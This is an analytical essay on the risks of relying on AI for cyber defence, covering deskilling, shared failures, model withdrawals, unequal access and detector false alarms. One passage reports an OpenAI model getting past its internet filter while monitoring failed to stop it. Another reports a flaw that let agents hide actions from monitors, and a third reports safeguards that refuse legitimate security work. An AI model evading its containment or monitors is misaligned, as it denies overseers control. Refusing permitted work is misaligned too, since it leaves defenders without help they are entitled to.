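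Tools that detect AI-made images and videos could mislead people about the fakes they miss. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate. The same mistake is easy to make with AI detectors, though the experiment didn't test them. Suppose 20 videos in 100 are fake, and a detector flags 14 of the fakes and no genuine videos. Of the 86 videos without a flag, 6 are fake. The detector makes someone who used to believe every video safer, but it may not help someone who used to check important videos and now relies on it instead.

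In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and used the gap to reach an outside chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected an automatic shutdown, and there was confusion when it didn't happen. Staff had checked the alarm promptly, so the misplaced trust seems to have been in the shutdown.

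Monitoring can also fail without raising an alarm. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this. If an agent had used the flaw, anyone relying on the monitors could have mistaken the lack of alarms for evidence of safety.

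### Do people lose the skill?

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that detects these growths during the examination. They then used it in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

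The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The doctors may have searched less thoroughly, since it would be surprising if people so experienced had forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. According to The Hospitalist's website, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". Zhou also cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI detection. If the cause is a habit like this, doctors could probably recover faster than if they had lost the skill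 itself.

The tool may not be to blame. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Rushed doctors might withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but Zhou notes that the study didn't report withdrawal times. It is also unclear whether the centres assigned all the later patients at random. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate slightly.

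The results with AI are also odd. Doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, according to Scimex, a lower rate than before the tool arrived. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The Polish result could be chance, or the doctors' new habits could have lowered their performance even with AI. But a heavier workload or a change in patients could also explain it, by reducing detection both with and without AI.

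Other research on colonoscopy is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, discusses a Japanese study in which detection without AI improved over three years. But doctors in that study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the tool as with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths, which would mean that some of the harm occurs while the tool is in use.

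A security analyst does a similar job, looking for rare signs of danger in a long stream of ordinary activity. The Polish study therefore makes it plausible that experienced analysts who had recently started using AI would miss more attacks on days without it than they did before adopting it. The study can't show whether they would, or by how much. It also can't show what happens to new analysts who have never worked without AI, because all the doctors had years of practice.

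Direct evidence is scarce even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found it only in the Polish study. Security teams are harder to study because nobody knows how many intrusions they miss. Researchers could get around this by planting harmless simulated attacks, switching off the AI on randomly chosen days, and counting how many of the attacks the analysts find.

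### What if everyone uses the same defence?

Suppose 100 organisations each have a separate defence with a 1% chance of failing in any year. They could instead share a better defence with a 0.5% chance of failing, but its failure would bring down all 100 organisations at once.

| | 100 separate defences | One shared defence |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of organisations that fail each year | 1 | 0.5 |
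| Chance that ten or more fail in the same year | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1 in 200 |

In this example, the shared defence halves the average number of failures but concentrates them in one rare disaster, as a levee can do with floods. It is the better choice if 100 failures at once do 100 times as much harm as one. But when one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take its patients to another hospital, unless every hospital nearby has failed too. The shared defence becomes the worse choice once each failure does more than twice as much harm in a general breakdown as it would alone.

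A hospital choosing for itself may not take this into account. If the extra harm falls on patients with nowhere else to go, rather than on the hospital's budget, the shared product will look better to every hospital even if it makes the region worse off.

The outage of 19 July 2024 was a failure of this kind, though it involved neither an attack nor an AI failure. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update to its defensive software, which made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, so the crashes grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

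A later case did involve machine learning. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, uses a machine-learning system to tell human visitors from bots. On 18 November 2025, an oversized data file for this system crashed servers across Cloudflare's network and made many popular sites unavailable for hours. The cause was an ordinary fault in the software around the model, not a misclassification of visitors.

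Defences from different companies can also share a weak component. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that other widely used web software relies on. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but did not release a new version then. A company that bought two security products to avoid depending on one might still have depended on Brotli in both.

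### What if the supplier withdraws it?

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone.

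The government was worried about a method Amazon researchers had used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this method gave attackers nothing new, because less capable models could find the same flaws. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

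Most users could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept working, and few organisations could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days. The partners using Mythos 5 for defence lost more, if Anthropic is right that no other model was as good at finding flaws. The suspension is good evidence that a government can remove a defensive tool overnight, but it doesn't show how much harm this would do to organisations that had relied on one for years.

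Fable 5 was also less useful to some defenders when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic redirects blocked requests to an older model, so users get a weaker tool rather than none. This problem is hard to avoid because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether the person plans to repair it or exploit it.

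A supplier can also restrict access for commercial reasons. A week after Fable 5's return, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge by use, then gave subscribers until 12 July after complaints (Android Authority, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026). In September OpenAI stopped accepting new $200-a-month subscriptions because it lacked enough computing capacity (Osmonbekov, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, 2026). A shortage like this would matter most during a large wave of attacks, when many organisations would want extra help at once.

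OpenAI's pause after the September incident, by contrast, shouldn't count as a case of customers losing a defence, because there is no clear evidence that they lost their AI agents. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, on 1 October. Exame adds that the security changes affected research environments, which are separate from those customers use. During an earlier pause in August, work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause may still have delayed later products.

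### Is it riskier to do without?

An organisation that refuses AI defence avoids depending on it, but then has only people to defend against automated attacks. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It sells such models, so it has an interest in people believing this. But its own tests give the claim some support, because AI agents found previously unknown flaws in its research systems that it could then repair.

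How well people cope when the AI is off, and when the attacks come, determine whether dependence cancels the benefit. In an invented example, an organisation faces 100 serious attacks a year. Practised staff without AI stop 80% of them, and staff with AI stop 98%. The AI is unavailable for 5% of the year, or about 18 days, during which staff who have lost their skills stop only 40% of attacks.

| | Break-ins a year if attacks are spread evenly | Break-ins a year if half the attacks come while the AI is off |
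|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 20 |
| AI, and staff keep their skills | 2.9 | 11 |
| AI, and staff lose their skills | 4.9 | 31 |

If attacks come at random times, AI is a large improvement even for an organisation whose staff have lost their skills. But attackers can learn of a public suspension and strike while it lasts. If more than about 31% of attacks come during the suspension, AI does that organisation more harm than good. If staff keep their skills, AI never does more harm than good, whenever the attacks come.

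The case for AI gets stronger as attacks improve. If practised staff could stop only half of them, the organisation without AI would suffer 50 break-ins a year. One with AI would suffer about 39, even if half the attacks came during the outage and its unpractised staff stopped only a quarter of those. It would then be better to use AI and prepare for losing it than to refuse it to avoid dependence.

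### Which safeguards would help?

Using several suppliers reduces the chance that everyone fails together. If the 100 organisations split evenly between two shared defences, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one organisation still fails every two years. But the chance that all 100 fail in the same year drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000 if the two defences fail independently. They may not if both suppliers build on the same AI model or compression tool.

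Installing two security products on every computer makes an attack less likely to get through, but either product could crash the computer. A second product on the same machine would not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage. A hospital that is worried about crashes should install the second product on separate machines, and make sure those machines can keep the most urgent services running.

Organisations could also wait briefly before installing updates. A two-hour delay would have avoided CrowdStrike's faulty update. The same delay leaves a known flaw open for two more hours, but the added risk is usually small compared with that from the days or months many organisations already take to install a fix. A supplier can get most of the benefit by sending each update to a small share of its customers first.

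An organisation could guard against withdrawal by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier could withdraw it, but it would probably be several months behind the best closed models, and someone would have to maintain it. A contract that promised notice before withdrawal would have helped little in June 2026, when the government's order took effect at once.

Skills need practice, so staff should regularly work without the AI. In the example above, turning it off on the real network for one day a month would add about 0.6 break-ins a year, even with practised staff. A drill with planted attacks on a copy of the network avoids these extra break-ins and shows how many attacks the staff miss. But drills take time away from other work, and managers may be tempted to cancel them after a few quiet years.

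The drills should include recovery, since some failures will still get through. After the CrowdStrike outage, many technicians needed a separate recovery key for each encrypted computer, and a list of keys is no use if it is stored on a server that has also crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals were back to normal much sooner. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft pointed to Delta's own systems. The faulty update crashed the airlines' computers, but it can't by itself explain why Delta took so much longer to recover.

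## Who is left exposed when AI defences protect some and not others?

A small clinic may never get an AI defence, so it may never come to depend on one. Suppose the large hospital across town uses AI to find and repair flaws in its systems, and the clinic can't. If nothing else changes, the clinic is as safe as before. But its risk goes up if criminals who can't get into the hospital try the clinic instead. The clinic can also suffer without any attack, for example if the hospital's new fraud filter mistakes the clinic's invoices for fakes and blocks payment.

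The missed improvement may be unfair, but it isn't maladaptation by the definition used for levees. The extra attacks would be, because the hospital's defence would have pushed risk onto someone else, as a sea wall can. The blocked invoices are a new harm, unrelated to the number of criminals. Giving the clinic the hospital's security software might stop the attacks, but it wouldn't get the invoices paid.

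### Who could use the strongest models in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a selected group instead of releasing it to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

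That is a sensible way to choose the first 200 organisations, but it leaves out almost every clinic and town council. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, the programme had reached one in a thousand. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, which a clinic with no security staff could hardly do.

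Poorer countries were mostly left out too. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries in the June expansion. None is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that isn't rich. More countries benefit than the list shows, because many of the new partners maintain software that other countries use.

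The restrictions exist because the same model can also be used to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. An organisation still waiting for access by then would face attackers using these new models without having used one for its own defence.

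By late 2026 access was much wider. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in the help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders models that refuse fewer security requests.

| Access | Who can apply | What approval adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2, with fewer blocks on defensive work | Paid plan, identity check |
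| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Evidence of expertise, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids | Review with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra | For individuals: paid plan, identity check, hardware security key |
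| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised cyber models | Separate approval, stronger verification |

A volunteer who maintains free software can therefore apply to use Anthropic's strongest cyber model, but can use Astra only with its standard safeguards. The price has also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40, about two thirds less.

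The clinic is now more likely to lack someone who can use the model than permission to use it. Anthropic lets security firms apply to use its models on behalf of customers, who receive only the finished work. Such a firm would probably help the clinic more than an account of its own would.

Outsiders cannot easily check who has benefited. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave a small group of testers full access to Astra's cyber capabilities in September, it said the group included the American government but declined to name the other organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of them were hospitals or local councils.

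How strict the vetting should be depends on how well the checks work, and on how much more damage a criminal could do with this model than with an open-weight one he can already download. Suppose 1,000 more people apply for access. One is a criminal who would do $20 million of damage with the model, and each of the others would prevent $30,000 of losses. Admitting them all would prevent about $30 million of losses, for a net gain of about $10 million. If two of the applicants were criminals, admitting them all would lead to a net loss of about $10 million.

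A developer may be too strict by this standard, because people will blame it for giving a criminal access but rarely for refusing a clinic. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to be less strict, at least with customers who can pay.

### Does a defence send attackers to the next target?

A thief who sees a lock on a steering wheel can move on to the next car. If he can't tell which cars have a defence, he has to worry about all of them. Suppose he earns $2,000 from stealing an ordinary car, but stealing one with a tracker gets him arrested, which is as bad for him as losing $5,000. Half the cars on a street have trackers. If stickers mark those cars, he takes one without a sticker and gains $2,000. If nothing marks them, he would lose an average of $1,500 per theft (half of $2,000 minus half of $5,000), so he leaves the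 whole street alone. With these figures, hidden trackers protect every car once more than two in seven have one.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a tracker of this kind in the United States. It is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car, and thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. Its arrival in an area was associated with a sharp fall in car theft. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that Boston's car theft rate had halved since Lojack arrived, although some of that fall might have happened anyway.

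Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra Lojack car tracker in a high-crime area brought benefits worth fifteen times its cost. But the buyer got less than a tenth of those benefits, so drivers would buy far fewer trackers than would be best for everyone.

In Mexico the same device had a different effect because thieves knew which cars had it. Ford installed Lojack free in some new models, but only in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 and found that the theft risk of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the scheme rose by about 22 a year. The trackers still prevented nearly 100 thefts a year overall, but they made theft more likely for some drivers in other states.

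Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. He couldn't use the other states as an ordinary comparison group because thieves might have moved there. With this method, anything else that changed thefts of those Fords at the same time would distort the result. He found no clear increase in thefts of other models, which suggests that the thieves wanted particular cars, probably for their parts.

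Neither study can show which pattern cybercrime follows, and there are reasons to expect it to differ from car theft. A thief can drive away only one car at a time, so taking one spares another. Automated attacks can hit thousands of organisations at once, so the clinic may be attacked whether or not the hospital has a defence. Criminals are more likely to switch targets when their own time is scarce, for example because somebody has to negotiate each ransom. Cheap AI attacks could make such displacement rarer, but only because criminals could attack both the hospital and the clinic.

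The Mexican thefts suggest that criminals who do move will look for similar targets. A gang that has learned to break into one brand of patient-records software will probably try other hospitals and clinics that use it.

Hidden defences may also deter less online. The car thief stays away because an arrest would cost him $5,000. A criminal in a country that won't arrest him loses little when hidden monitoring catches him, so he can keep trying even if nine targets in ten have it. But a failed attack can expose a secret flaw that took him months to find. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the criminal can't use it against anyone who installs the fix, so the hospital's monitoring may protect the clinic too. The false documents that Bernardi and colleagues suggest could also protect companies that don't use them. If buyers of stolen files can't tell which companies plant fakes, they will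 pay less for files from any company.

Project Glasswing might allow researchers to test whether attacks shift towards unprotected organisations, because its partners got Mythos Preview at a known time. Researchers could compare attacks on partners with attacks on similar organisations outside the programme, before and after that time. The test would be difficult because many victims don't disclose break-ins. The partners also repaired software that outsiders use, which could hide a shift.

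### Whom do detectors wrongly flag?

A detector's overall error rate can hide who suffers from its mistakes. Suppose a university checks 1,200 honest essays for AI writing. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the 1,000 essays by native English speakers and 5% of the 200 by other students. Each group receives ten false accusations and the overall error rate is 1.7%, but a student in the smaller group is five times as likely to be falsely accused. A supplier that had tested the detector only on native speakers' essays would advertise an error rate of 1%.

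In 2023, researchers found a gap of this kind when detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged essays by non-native English writers much more often than essays by native speakers. Both the detectors and the AI models have changed since then, so the finding shows that such a gap can arise, but not how large it is now. A university can measure the current gap by running a detector it might use today on essays that its own students wrote under supervision. Banks should test their fraud filters in the same way. A filter trained mainly on other customers might flag a migrant who sends most of her wages abroad, but a bank would need recent error rates for each group to tell whether the filter wrongly flags migrants more often.

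The safeguards on cyber-capable models also make mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could wrongly flag legitimate activity. Anthropic tells even its approved users to expect some blocks on work that its rules allow.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much approval can matter. OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

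Some of the refusals were reasonable, so these figures don't measure errors. One request was for a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without the computer's usual permission prompts, and a model has good reason to refuse that to a stranger. But an honest tester who works alone can't normally apply for Daybreak Red and so gets almost none of this help, while an equally honest tester at an approved company gets nearly all of it.

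When an AI model refuses a tester's request, the tester is no worse off than without the model. But a student falsely accused of cheating can lose a degree, and a family whose account is frozen can be left unable to pay the rent. People who use detectors to punish someone or withhold money should therefore accept far fewer false alarms, and should look for other evidence before they act.

### Which remedies reach the people left out?

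Repairing shared software can protect people whom no access programme reaches, whereas a private filter protects only the network it runs on. A flaw in a component that 10,000 organisations use can expose all of them, but a single repair can also reach all of them. An attacker who fails at one organisation then can't use the same flaw against any other that has installed the new version.

Suppose the repair costs $50,000 and saves the 10,000 organisations an average of $20 a year each. Their combined savings would cover the cost in three months, but no single organisation would spend $50,000 to save $20 a year. Lojack's buyers faced the same problem, which is a good reason for governments or large companies to pay.

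One repair of this kind began when OpenAI used a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Google fixed the flaw, and the clinic's receptionist gets the fix when Chrome updates, even if nobody at the clinic has heard of Daybreak.

Finding software flaws is now often easier than repairing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with the security company Trail of Bits to repair open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of its maintainers already get more reports than they can easily handle, so engineers check the AI's findings first. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports across 19 projects in the first week. This start is promising, but the maintainers still have to accept the changes.

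Subsidies could pay for more of this work if they go to the right people. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits went to Project Glasswing's participants, including some, such as Apple and Microsoft, that hardly needed the help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits pay for use of the model but not for volunteers' time. If checking and installing repairs is the bottleneck, as Anthropic says, an extra dollar may now do more good as cash than as credits.

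The same announcement describes a way to widen access without letting customers use the model directly. Security products can run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a suggested repair or an alert. The customer can't ask for an attack, so the supplier can serve people it hasn't vetted as thoroughly.

The clinic buys almost all its software, so it also depends on the sellers to fix flaws. A law could require them to repair known flaws for as long as a product is in normal use, and to install the repairs automatically unless the customer objects. This would raise prices somewhat, and sellers would have to release updates in stages to avoid another outage like CrowdStrike's. The law would not help with an old scanner whose maker has already gone out of business.

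Sellers of detectors need different duties, because better repairs don't help a student or supplier who is wrongly flagged. They could be required to publish recent false-alarm rates for the groups their product will be used on, and the university or hospital using it to offer a quick appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. A phone number that somebody answers may help the clinic with the blocked invoices more than a slightly better filter would.
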